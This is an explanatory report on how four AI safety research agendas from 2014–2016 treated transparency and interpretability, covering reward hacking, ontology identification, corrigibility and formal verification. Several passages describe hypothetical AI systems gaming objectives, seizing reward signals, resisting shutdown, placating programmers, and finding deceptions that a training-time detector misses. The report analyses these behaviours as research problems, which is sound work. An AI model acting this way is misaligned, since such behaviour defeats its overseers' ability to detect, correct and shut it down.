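# How the AI safety research agendas of 2015 and 2016 treated transparency

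## What transparency meant in 2015 and 2016, and the four documents

AI safety research is technical work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm their designers did not intend. Four research agendas for the field appeared between December 2014 and July 2016, each listing problems to work on and arguing for that choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wrote two. The third accompanied an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that supports research on making AI robust and beneficial. The fourth came from a team centred on Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a proposal for training AI systems on a learned model of what their users want, cites all four together among the problem definitions it builds on.

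None of the four documents includes transparency in its list of problems. This is a little odd, because transparency, the degree to which people can understand what an AI system is doing and why, already had a research literature by 2016. The documents differ a good deal in how they do treat the subject, and understanding those differences requires some basic machine learning.

### Trained networks, objectives and rewards

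A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called its parameters. Programmers choose how to arrange the network's simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its parameters, adds up the results and passes a number on. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters. It starts from arbitrary values, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough adjustments, the network may tell cats from dogs very well, even though nobody has written a rule for doing so.

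The objective function is the formal quantity that training maximises (or minimises, if the quantity is an error). In supervised learning, every training example comes with its correct answer, and the objective is usually prediction error. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment without being given correct answers, observes the result and receives a number called the reward. Training pushes the agent towards ways of acting that collect more reward. In the usual formulation, the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

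Anything the designer wanted but left out of the objective function has no influence on training. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If it is rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it never finds any. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) describe a program that learns to play a video game from its score. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about. They add that greater capability can make this problem worse, because a smarter learner is better at finding loopholes.

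Such things are hard to catch by looking inside the network. Anyone who has the file can print every parameter, but the printout is of little use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict test of whether a person understands a model. The person must be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is vague, but the limits of human patience keep the vagueness to a few orders of magnitude, and a large network is far outside that range. Its individual numbers also seldom correspond to anything a person has a word for. The training procedure was also hard to analyze. One can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will settle on a unique solution, but Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network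 (one with many layers) would work on a new problem.

A network that nobody can interpret may give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Taylor and colleagues retell an old story, which they call a parable, about a network that the US Army built to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. The network did suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, and it was sorting the pictures by brightness. They back the parable with an anecdote from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier that identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the air bubbles, which varied with the day the slide was made.

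Lipton takes a firmer example from medicine, which Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients as lower risk if they also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that kept them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same source would have confirmed the pattern, since those records reflected the same treatment, so someone had to find out what the model was relying on.

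### One word, several aims

Lipton, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, wrote his paper for a workshop on interpretability at a machine-learning conference in 2016 and revised it the following year. He was annoyed that many papers called their models interpretable but hardly any defined the term. He went through the reasons people gave for wanting interpretability and found that they wanted different things from it. Some wanted grounds for trusting a model, while others wanted clues to causes in the world, confidence that a model would work under new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness.

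Lipton did find a common thread, which is that people ask for an interpretation when the formal objective fails to capture what they care about. An employer's hiring algorithm should weigh productivity, ethics and legality, but only productivity is easy to put into an objective function. The safety agendas are concerned with the same gap between what designers write down and what they want, so Lipton's paper is more relevant to them than its examples of credit scores and hospital patients suggest.

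Writers also used the terms differently. Lipton treated "transparency" as one branch of "interpretability", but most of the safety documents preferred "transparency" as the general word. This report follows the safety documents because that is simpler, and uses "interpretability" for the part of transparency that concerns a model's internal workings or the reasons for its outputs. "Transparency" still had at least four senses in the writing of those years.

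Seeing how a model works inside is the most literal of them. Lipton divides it into three levels. A person might grasp the whole model at once, in the step-by-step manner described above, have an intuitive account of each part (this input is blood pressure, that parameter is the strength of its link to risk), or understand the learning algorithm. A model can be transparent at one level and not at another. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the step-by-step test, and a compact neural network could do better, although people often call linear models transparent and neural networks opaque. Readable parts can also be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

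Explaining a single decision is different and often easier. A program that labels a tumour malignant can show a doctor the most similar earlier tumours, which the doctor may find helpful without learning how the program works. Lipton calls such explanations post-hoc. They can be added to an opaque model afterwards without reducing its accuracy, but they may be plausible and false. He cites a system in which one model learned to act and a second learned to put the first one's strategy into words. The second model was trained on explanations from human players, so it learned to produce similar explanations, which may or may not describe what the first model was doing. Lipton's human example is a college admissions office that credits an applicant's "leadership" for a decision it made for less respectable reasons. He concedes that the line between this sense and the literal one is blurry, because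 some post-hoc methods are meant to identify what particular parameters do.

For an agent, transparency can also concern its goal. Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, but he pointed readers to research by Anca Dragan and colleagues on legible robot motion, meaning motion that lets an onlooker tell what the robot is about to do. Amodei and colleagues used "goal transparency" for a similar property, that an outside observer can easily infer what the agent is trying to do. An agent could have this property even if no one could read its network, because the observer infers the goal from its behaviour.

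Finally, transparency can mean the openness of institutions. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) ask how best to encourage "transparency and public discourse" about autonomous weapons. This is a question about public policy, and progress in interpreting neural networks would not answer it. Some later authors reserve the word for this general kind of openness. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez list ways to hold AI systems to account, putting open data, open processes and open-source software under "transparency" and entering interpretable models and post-hoc inspection separately. The separation is sensible because a company can publish all of a network's code and parameters even if nobody understands the network.

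### The four documents

The oldest of the four documents is *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which MIRI released on 23 December 2014. They considered machines smarter than humans, whatever their design. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* describes six supporting papers that cover the details. According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, the intended readers were mostly technical people, including AI scientists.

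In July 2016, MIRI announced a new title for Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, to keep readers from confusing the paper with a second agenda that was about to appear. The wording had also changed. In the first version, Soares and Fallenstein held that "the theory" must come first in safety-critical applications, but in the retitled version they ask this only of "certain theoretical insights". Both versions carry the report number 2014–8, and people cite both as 2014 and the chapter in a Springer anthology as 2017. People usually call all of them "the agent-foundations agenda".

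Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the FLI priorities for the open letter of January 2015, with input from people who attended a conference on the future of AI that year. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of FLI. More than 8,000 people signed the letter. *AI Magazine* printed the article later in 2015, and the copy on the preprint server arXiv dates from February 2016, so the year in a citation is a poor guide to when the list was written. The article has the widest audience of the four documents. It raises questions for economists, lawyers and philosophers, from unemployment to liability for driverless cars, before it turns to computer science.

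*Concrete Problems* followed in June 2016 and was aimed at the machine-learning community. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain led it, with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané, also of Google Brain. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a machine-learning system's poor design, and they wanted problems that people could run experiments on straight away. They thought talk of superintelligence was unnecessary for this and tended to invite speculation. A year earlier, Olah had co-written "Inceptionism", a Google post about visualising what an image network has learned, and Lipton cites it.

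On 27 July 2016, MIRI announced its second agenda, on machine learning, by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. The first agenda made no assumption about how advanced AI would come about, whereas this one addressed the case in which it arrives fairly soon and develops from existing machine learning. It surveys eight topics, and the authors had very strong guarantees in mind, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after some period. In the announcement, *New paper*, MIRI said it would divide its time about equally between the two agendas. A talk at the EA Global conference, reproduced in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), presented the ideas to a general audience. The agenda was republished in a collection on the ethics of AI as Taylor (2020), *Alignment for advanced machine learning systems*.

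The people behind these documents knew each other's work, and several knew each other. Russell and colleagues cite MIRI's first agenda and at least five of its six supporting papers, mostly in their section on long-term research. Amodei and colleagues mention the FLI priorities, describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own, and thank Dewey and Taylor in their acknowledgements. Christiano had the most ties across the documents. An FLI grant supported him while he worked on *Concrete Problems*, and Taylor and colleagues say that conversations with him inspired some of their topics. Taylor and colleagues also took the name of one topic from Soares and Fallenstein and matched several of their problems to similar ones in *Concrete Problems*. For instance, the problem that the two MIRI papers call domesticity or impact measures is close to the one that *Concrete Problems* calls avoiding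 negative side effects.

So an omission shared by all four lists is weaker evidence than four separate judgements would be. Still, the authors had different strategies. MIRI wrote in the announcement that the agent-foundations agenda starts with the problems people understand least, while *Concrete Problems* starts with those that apply most readily to present systems. A topic missing from both was at least left out under two different strategies.

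### Four places a topic can have

An agenda can list a topic as a separate problem with its own questions, treat it as a means to solving another problem, mention it as a related topic that is worthwhile but for others to work on, or leave it out.

The documents treat formal verification, which means proving that a system satisfies a stated property, quite differently. Russell and colleagues give it one heading under short-term research and another under long-term research. Amodei and colleagues list it as one of several possible defences against reward hacking, in which an agent games its objective function. Soares and Fallenstein call program verification absolutely crucial for extremely reliable programs but leave it out of their agenda, mainly because an active community already works on it.

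Transparency counts as a problem rather than a means if the authors give it open questions and a standard of success that do not depend on another problem. One objection is that if Lipton is right that people always want interpretability for the sake of something else, it could never be more than a means. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), which takes his paper as a case study, reads him in much this way, as holding that interpretability serves human purposes and does not reveal an independent reality. But hardly anyone wants a formal proof for its own sake either, and verification still got its own headings.

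The sorting also has to separate the different senses of "transparency", because a search for the word would count a document that may discuss the openness of governments and have nothing on the inside of a neural network. The common description of interpretability as a "cross-cutting aid" in these agendas needs similar care. It presents interpretability as a means, and to be accurate it requires that interpretability help with several of an agenda's problems, so a single mention under one heading would not be enough.

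## MIRI's agent-foundations agenda: formal understanding before inspection

In 2014, the machines that Soares and Fallenstein wanted to make safe did not exist, and nobody knew how they would work. They gave this as their reason for studying the theory of reasoning and decision-making instead of any particular kind of program. They said nothing about transparency. Having no machine to inspect might explain why they would say little about it, but their complete silence is harder to explain because MIRI had published a long post on the subject sixteen months earlier.

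### Three parts and four tests

The largest part of the agenda concerns highly reliable agent designs, under which an agent would pursue its goals dependably even in situations its programmers never imagined. Soares and Fallenstein divide this part into four topics. Realistic world-models concern how an agent can learn about a world that it is part of. Decision theory concerns what makes one available action better than another. Logical uncertainty arises when a reasoner has the facts but not the time to work out everything that follows from them. Vingean reflection, named after Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. The two shorter parts of the agenda cover error tolerance and value specification. Error tolerance means building agents that let people correct them, since Soares and Fallenstein regard mistakes in early systems as inevitable. Value specification means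 giving the system the right goals, mostly by having it learn them, because nobody could write them all out.

Four tests guided the choice of topics. A problem had to be tractable, with concrete questions that people could start on at once, and uncrowded, meaning that ordinary AI research would probably not solve it anyway. It also had to be focused, so that a solution would help people build aligned systems rather than just intelligent ones, and unsafe to delegate to machines. The last requirement comes from the idea that early AI systems will do much of the later research. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor, and most agents would have reason to do that job well. But it would be reckless to ask an agent with reasons to deceive its programmers to design agents without such reasons.

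The authors did not apply all four criteria equally strictly. They kept decision theory and logical uncertainty while admitting that some people see both as general AI theory. But they excluded program verification, which they thought crucial, because the field was already crowded. A topic's absence from the agenda is therefore poor evidence that they thought it unimportant. They may have considered transparency important and still left it out, as they did with verification, though they never said so.

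### What the text contains

The words "transparency", "transparent", "inspection", "inspect", "opacity", "opaque" and "interpretability" do not appear in the five sections of the retitled agenda. "Black box" appears under logical uncertainty, in a teaching example about a box containing an extremely complicated contraption that takes in a ball and drops it down one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which contraption is in the box can't say where the ball will come out, and someone with the full blueprint may be no better off, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. The person with the blueprint is in much the same position as someone holding a printout of a neural network's parameters, but Soares and Fallenstein use the example to ask how an agent should assign probabilities to conclusions it has not had time to derive.

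In their closing discussion, Soares and Fallenstein warn that systems built from "poorly understood heuristics" might become superintelligent for reasons nobody quite understands, and that people would be unlikely to succeed in aligning such systems afterwards. They propose developing the theory beforehand. The first version has a longer discussion that gives the same warning, but neither discussion suggests inspecting the systems' internals.

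In their discussion of decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein describe work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues on programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with access to each other's source code. Each program chooses its move based on what it can prove about its opponent, and some manage to cooperate without being exploitable. This is a kind of transparency, but programs read the code, not people, and the approach depends on source code that is suited to proof.

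The section on value learning comes a little closer to describing a way for people to learn about a system. A training set that labels happy humans as good might teach an agent to build animatronic figures that look happy. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a system that identifies ambiguities in its training data and asks its operators about them. An operator asked "do these have to be real humans?" would learn something about how the system interpreted its examples. But the questions are meant to inform the system, and the operators' insight is a by-product.

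MIRI already knew about transparency when it left the topic out of its agenda. Its *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) describes a view, common among safety engineers, that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it and looking inside allows further checks, but that the most powerful AI methods tend to be the hardest to inspect. The post covers early remedies, such as extracting human-readable rules from a neural network or finding the inputs that most strongly activate a particular unit. It proposes that people who want safe AI could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque methods clearer.

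The post also raises sensible doubts. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but it is not obvious that this still holds at 100,000 of each. Some of a system's apparent transparency might come from its user interface. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Steinhardt all gave feedback on the post, so two of the later agendas had at least one co-author who knew the argument, but the December 2014 agenda included none of it.

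### Understanding the problem first

Soares and Fallenstein asked instead for a formal understanding of why a system should behave well. To them, this meant knowing precisely what problem people want the system to solve and why this particular system should solve it.

They thought testing could not replace either half. Their example is a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which breeds designs by variation and selection, to make an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would never have revealed this possibility. The example also supports inspection, since somebody presumably found the radio by examining the finished circuit.

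Chess is their model of the understanding they wanted. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must be a hoax. He was right about the hoax, but his reason was that no machine could play chess: in a calculation each step follows necessarily from the last, and in chess no move does. Claude Shannon's paper of 1950 supplied what Poe lacked, a description of the ideal solution. In modern notation, let V(s) be 1 if the player to move in position s can force a win, 0 if best play leads to a draw, and −1 if the opponent can force a win. Then

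V(s) = max over legal moves m of −V(s after m).

Finished games have known values, and the rule works backwards from them through the tree of possible moves to give the opening position a value. No computer can search the whole tree, but the equation defines the value V that a chess program is meant to estimate, so a programmer can ask whether a rule of thumb such as "count the pieces" estimates V well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted foundations of this kind for general intelligence.

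Soares gave a more practical illustration the next summer, when MIRI (2015) published his account of its approach. Someone who knows probability theory can examine a learning program's prior, meaning the probabilities it starts from, and check it for zeros. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e is

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e),

so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. The researcher has found something the program can never learn without running a single test. Soares said MIRI's programme aimed at tools to "inspect and analyze" smarter-than-human search processes before anyone deploys them, and by tools he meant theory of this sort. He did mention transparency tools for neural networks, as something many other researchers were already working on.

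Interpretability researchers usually try to find out what a system does after it has been trained and works. MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, doubted that safety could come that late. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a discussion with the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he said that he knew of no technique for turning a powerful engine "built of arbitrary stuff" into a friendly AI, and that designers would have to care about safety from the start.

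A person who had never heard of game trees would struggle to judge even a perfectly readable chess network, because they wouldn't know what it should be computing. But in the example of the prior, the zeros are easy to find only if the program keeps its hypotheses and their probabilities somewhere a person can read them, and a trained neural network has no such list. Soares and Fallenstein postponed the second half of their formal understanding, an account of why a practical system solves the abstract problem, until practical smarter-than-human systems existed. For a trained network, that half would probably involve a good deal of interpretability, since someone would have to establish what the parameters compute before arguing that it matches the theory.

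### Finding the diamond

Ontology identification is the part of the agenda closest to interpretability. An ontology, here, is the set of things a goal or a model uses to describe the world. A model may divide up the world differently from a goal. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to find the things the goal refers to in such a model, and what types of model make this possible. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the supporting paper, which treats the problem in more detail as one of learning and acting in an environment larger than the agent.

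The standard example is a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that diamond was chosen because it has a crisp definition (carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms). The example therefore doesn't require anyone to settle what human flourishing is. MIRI's 2015 essay poses the problem of programming such a machine on a computer the size of Jupiter, so that speed is not an obstacle either.

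For ordinary reinforcement learning there is an answer, at least on paper. The machine considers every program up to some length as a hypothesis about its surroundings. It discards those that contradict its observations and gives the remaining ones weights w(p), with more weight for simpler programs. It then picks the plan a that maximises

Σ w(p) r(p, a),

where r(p, a) is the total reward that program p predicts if the machine follows plan a. The machine never has to look inside p, because the predicted reward is part of p's output.

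A machine that values diamond instead of reward has to maximise Σ w(p) d(p, a), where d(p, a) is the amount of diamond in the future that p describes. Nobody knows how to compute d. Program p outputs predicted sense data, such as the pixels a camera will deliver. If p represents the diamond at all, it does so somewhere in its internal workings, where nothing is labelled "carbon".

Suppose the programmers identify by hand which parts of the machine's model represent carbon atoms. The machine keeps learning and replaces that model with one based on protons, neutrons and electrons, and later with one based on quantum fields. The old instructions for counting carbon atoms no longer refer to anything in the model, even though the world contains as much diamond as before. Soares thought people cope with this by reasoning outwards from the middle. They start with rocks and other people, and add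 atoms at a lower level without losing track of the rocks. He wanted world-models with several levels, so that the goal could keep referring to the same things when the model's physics changed, but he did not know how to build one even with unlimited computing power.

Programmers could avoid the problem by giving the machine a reward signal whenever it makes diamond, but the machine's best plan may then be to seize control of the signal. Soares and Fallenstein add that punishing attempts to do this would only encourage the machine to placate its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed.

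Soares wrote that such an agent needs world-models "amenable to inspection", which resembles interpretability, except that the agent itself does the inspecting. The diamond machine has to read its own model to choose its actions, and it could do so even if its programmers understood none of it. Good interpretability tools might let a person find the carbon atoms in a network's model, but that would not change the network's goal. Soares still saw a link, guessing in a footnote that solving the problem would bring a better grasp of the modelling that "programmer-inspectable reasoning" requires. This hoped-for side benefit is about as near as MIRI's early work on agent foundations came to making transparency to people a research aim.

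### Removing the reason to deceive

Transparency would help catch a system that deceives its operators, but Soares and Fallenstein preferred to build one with no reason to deceive. The supporting paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite rational agents' default incentives to resist.

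For example, an agent that expects a score of 100 from continuing its task and 20 from shutting down has a strong incentive to keep people away from its off switch. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, would add 80 to the score for shutting down whenever someone presses the switch, so the agent would gain nothing by preventing or causing the press. Soares and Fallenstein considered this a partial solution. One weakness is that an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the switch working.

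They argue that an agent simply penalised for deception would look for deceptions that the definition doesn't cover. Suppose its designers train it to maximise U − λD, where U measures success at the task, D is the output of a deception detector and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent does best when U is high and D is zero. Honest behaviour may achieve this, but so may any deception the detector misses, and a more capable agent will find more of those.

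This is a good argument against putting a detector into the objective, but a much weaker one against using it as an audit, where people look for deception, keep the results out of training, and switch the system off if they find any. An agent that knows about the audit might still try to fool it, but training would not have rewarded it for doing so.

Someone also has to check that the incentive to deceive is really gone. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examined a promising way to remove the incentive to resist shutdown. An agent that is unsure what people value should welcome a shutdown command, because the command is evidence that continuing would be bad. Carey constructed scenarios in which programmers make a mistake in the reward function that the agent is trying to learn about. The agent can then lose its incentive to obey, because it may be so confident in a wrong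 account of human values that it learns nothing useful from the command. The guarantee therefore fails in the case of programmer error, which error tolerance was meant to handle. The formal argument can't show when this has happened, but looking inside the system might. Formal work continues, and Nayebi (2026) has restated the 2015 idea as five conditions, starting with the agent's willingness to shut down when someone presses the button.

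Corrigibility also does not ensure that programmers can notice a mistake, which they must do before they can correct it. The explanatory website Arbital defines the term more broadly, so that a corrigible agent does not try to obscure its thought processes from its programmers. An agent can meet that condition and still be unreadable. Today's large networks, for example, would be very hard to read even if none of them tried to hide anything.

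### Dewey's doubts and MIRI's replies

Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the FLI priorities with two others, was in charge of technical AI safety research by 2017 at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant. That year he published his doubts about highly reliable agent design. He agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless they had some description of what it was doing that made them confident it was aligned, but he doubted whether MIRI's kind of theory would ever provide that description.

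Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought it pretty likely that MIRI's formalisms would not help anyone understand early advanced AI systems, especially if those systems arrived soon and so resembled the machine learning of the time. From what he had read and heard from researchers, it would be extremely hard to relate the leading systems of 2017 to such axioms. He also thought that if the work were very promising, more AI researchers would be enthusiastic about it. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and most of their feedback was discouraging.

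He gave this research about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if it matured while little other alignment work went on. He lowered that to about 10 per cent after allowing for alternatives. His preferred alternative was training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted someone to do MIRI's kind of research, partly because hardly anyone else would.

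Soares replied that he did not expect advanced AI code to need a proof of safety or to be free of bugs. He worried about small early choices that are very hard to undo, and compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to end text strings in C with a null character, which was still causing security holes decades later. He said MIRI studied logical uncertainty because every realistic system must reason under it, and understanding how a system reasons should help people ensure that its internal processes serve the intended goals. He cited the usefulness of Bayesian ideas in machine learning as a precedent.

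Dewey's view has held up better than MIRI's so far. Bayesian ideas did help people design and analyse learning programs, but they don't explain what a particular trained network is doing, and the leading systems are trained networks. MIRI's defence would still apply if some later kind of AI were built along more principled lines. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 survey of the same family of problems, keeps to the original strategy by separating the engineering from the question of what it means to build a learning agent.

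A MIRI researcher later made a blunter claim, stressing that it was a personal view. The researcher argued that AI systems built by the usual machine-learning methods will be completely uninterpretable and may end up with goals their designers did not intend, and that transparency work won't fix this. On this view, the only hope is to understand much more clearly what one is building. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that this argued against the current approach without yet supporting a different one. The claim is also somewhat circular, because it assumes that the systems will be uninterpretable, which is what transparency researchers hope to change. It is more persuasive as a forecast that they will fail.

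MIRI wanted people to be able to understand AI from its design, and was pessimistic about recovering that understanding afterwards. Its *Why AI Safety?* expresses the hope that the first developers of general AI will have designs available that are "more understandable and reliable" than present ones. MIRI's own approach did not succeed either, and Yudkowsky and Soares eventually came to feel that their past alignment research had failed.

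### Ontology identification since 2021

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, used the diamond example again. In this version, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system includes a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might leave a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, and the predictor's internal state might represent the theft even though the predicted video looks fine. The designers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?"

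They hope to get a direct translator, a reporter that finds whatever in the predictor corresponds to the diamond and reports on that. They may instead get a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. Both kinds answer correctly on every training example that people can label correctly, so the training data cannot distinguish them. This is ontology identification with a trained network in place of the hypothetical programs and with people as the ones who need the answer, and in this form it is a problem about interpretability.

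One natural idea is to prefer simple reporters. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* noted that this could rule out the direct translator, which may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor. A stranger worry in the same discussion is that if a correct translation depends on human values and a machine could learn it from a small set of factual answers, it is unclear where the information about values came from.

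Other researchers have returned to Soares's question about which types of model would make the task possible. A comment on *The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics* discusses making world-models interpretable by design, and suggests dividing a model so that some of its components correspond to human concepts. In its example, a system that has found a strawberry in one hypothesis must still be able to find it after moving to another. The same problem arises when a system's model changes from atoms to quantum physics.

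Shallow Review's *Theory*, a catalogue of alignment research, lists ten recent papers under agent foundations, on topics that include abstractions and concepts, so the field is small but still active. *An introduction to modular induction and some attempts to solve it*, a blog post from December 2025, starts from the problem that the world-models in current AI systems are mostly giant arrays of numbers. It argues that if people could interpret the individual parts, they could specify goals inside the model and would not have to rely on fine-tuning and human feedback to instil them. Soares and Fallenstein had hoped to write the goal into a model whose structure they understood from the start, whereas this newer plan requires people to interpret the model's parts first.

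## The Future of Life Institute's research priorities: verification without interpretability

Soares and Fallenstein left program verification to the researchers already working on it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark put it first among four headings for computer science research on robust AI. Their published article proposes no research on understanding a model's internals. A longer companion survey released by FLI does propose some, and FLI funded a little such work in 2015, so the article alone doesn't show the full range of research FLI was interested in.

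### The four headings

Russell and colleagues sort robustness research by the ways in which a system can fail to do what people want. Each heading appears twice, first for near-term systems such as driverless cars, trading programs and autonomous weapons, and again for systems that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They argue that even a small but non-negligible chance of such advanced systems justifies the long-term research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also note that Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

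| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proofs about the software of a driverless car | Proofs about systems that modify themselves |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Deciding what counts as good behaviour in an emergency | Systems that learn human values |
| Security | How can I prevent unauthorized access? | Software without exploitable flaws | Containers for systems that people don't trust |
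| Control | I built the system wrong; can I fix it? | Passing control between a car and its driver | Systems that don't resist shutdown |

The article has no question for security, so the one in the table comes from the companion text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*.

Some understanding of a model's internals could help under any of these headings, but Russell and colleagues don't mention it under any of them. They use the word "transparency" once, in the question about public discourse on autonomous weapons.

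### What a proof guarantees

A verification theorem for an agent has the form φ ⇒ ψ, meaning that if the environment satisfies assumption φ, the agent's behaviour satisfies requirement ψ. Russell and colleagues illustrate the weakness of such theorems with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. The robot is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps and cleans up the same dirt.

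Some invented numbers show where the proof goes wrong. Suppose the designers expect a filthy house and require the robot to pick up at least 500 grams of dirt an hour. The owner runs it in a room with 100 grams. The robot picks up all 100, dumps them, and repeats this until it has picked up 500. If c is the total it collects, d the total it dumps and F₀ the dirt at the start, the dirt left on the floor is

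F = F₀ − c + d.

The requirement concerns c, but the owner cares about F. A proof that the robot meets its requirement would be correct even though, for much of the hour, the floor would be as dirty as it was at the start.

Russell and colleagues recommend basing the requirement on how clean the floor is. Suppose ψ now states that F is at most 5 grams at the end of the hour, and φ states that nobody brings in more dirt. If a child walks in with muddy boots, φ is false and the theorem doesn't guarantee ψ. Even if φ holds, the robot could knock over a vase, vacuum up the pieces and still satisfy ψ. Further proofs can't fix this, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against. Russell and colleagues note that in ordinary software, too, a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code.

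Verification can still provide a guarantee that neither testing nor interpretability can. Suppose the robot must never move faster than 0.3 metres per second. Engineers can put a few lines of code between a learned controller and the motors to cap every command at that speed. They can prove those lines correct without looking at the controller, so the guarantee holds whatever the controller has learned, in every situation that φ allows, including those no tester thought of. Russell and colleagues mention a related idea, partial programs, in which a designer imposes structural constraints on an agent's behaviour and leaves the rest to learning.

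But speed is easy to state formally. To require that the robot never hits the cat, someone has to define "cat" in terms of the camera's numbers, which nobody can do. The designers could use a trained cat detector as the definition, but they would then prove only that the robot avoids whatever the detector classifies as a cat. They would still want to know what the detector responds to, which is a question for interpretability.

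### Proofs about things that learn

Russell and colleagues point to the success of seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Ordinary software like this runs on a machine whose behaviour the developers know, whereas a robot acts in surroundings that its designers know only in part. One way around this is to prove that the robot acts correctly given the information it has, and leave the real environment out of the theorem.

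Learning makes things harder, because the designers no longer write the part that matters most. Statistical learning theory provides guarantees known as ε–δ bounds. A textbook version covers a learner that chooses among N possible models and finds one that makes no mistakes on m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error rate on new examples is at most ε, provided that

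m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. Guaranteeing at most 1 per cent error would require about 2.2 billion examples. Russell and colleagues call such sample sizes prohibitive. They also object that the theory mostly covers rather unrealistic situations, such as supervised learning in which every example is drawn independently from the same source.

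The second limitation is more serious for safety. A bound like this could have held for the pneumonia model, whose low risk ratings for asthmatics were accurate until a hospital acted on them and so made φ false. Nothing in the mathematics would have revealed the problem, but a person who could see how the model used asthma might have noticed it straight away.

Researchers can also prove properties of a particular trained network. Russell and colleagues cite three works on this, including a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10 to the power of 1,888 forms, so a program cannot check every input. It can instead calculate the range of values each unit can output. If a unit computes 2x − 3y, and x and y both lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −3 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer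 gives limits on the network's final output for a whole range of inputs, without anyone needing to know what any unit represents.

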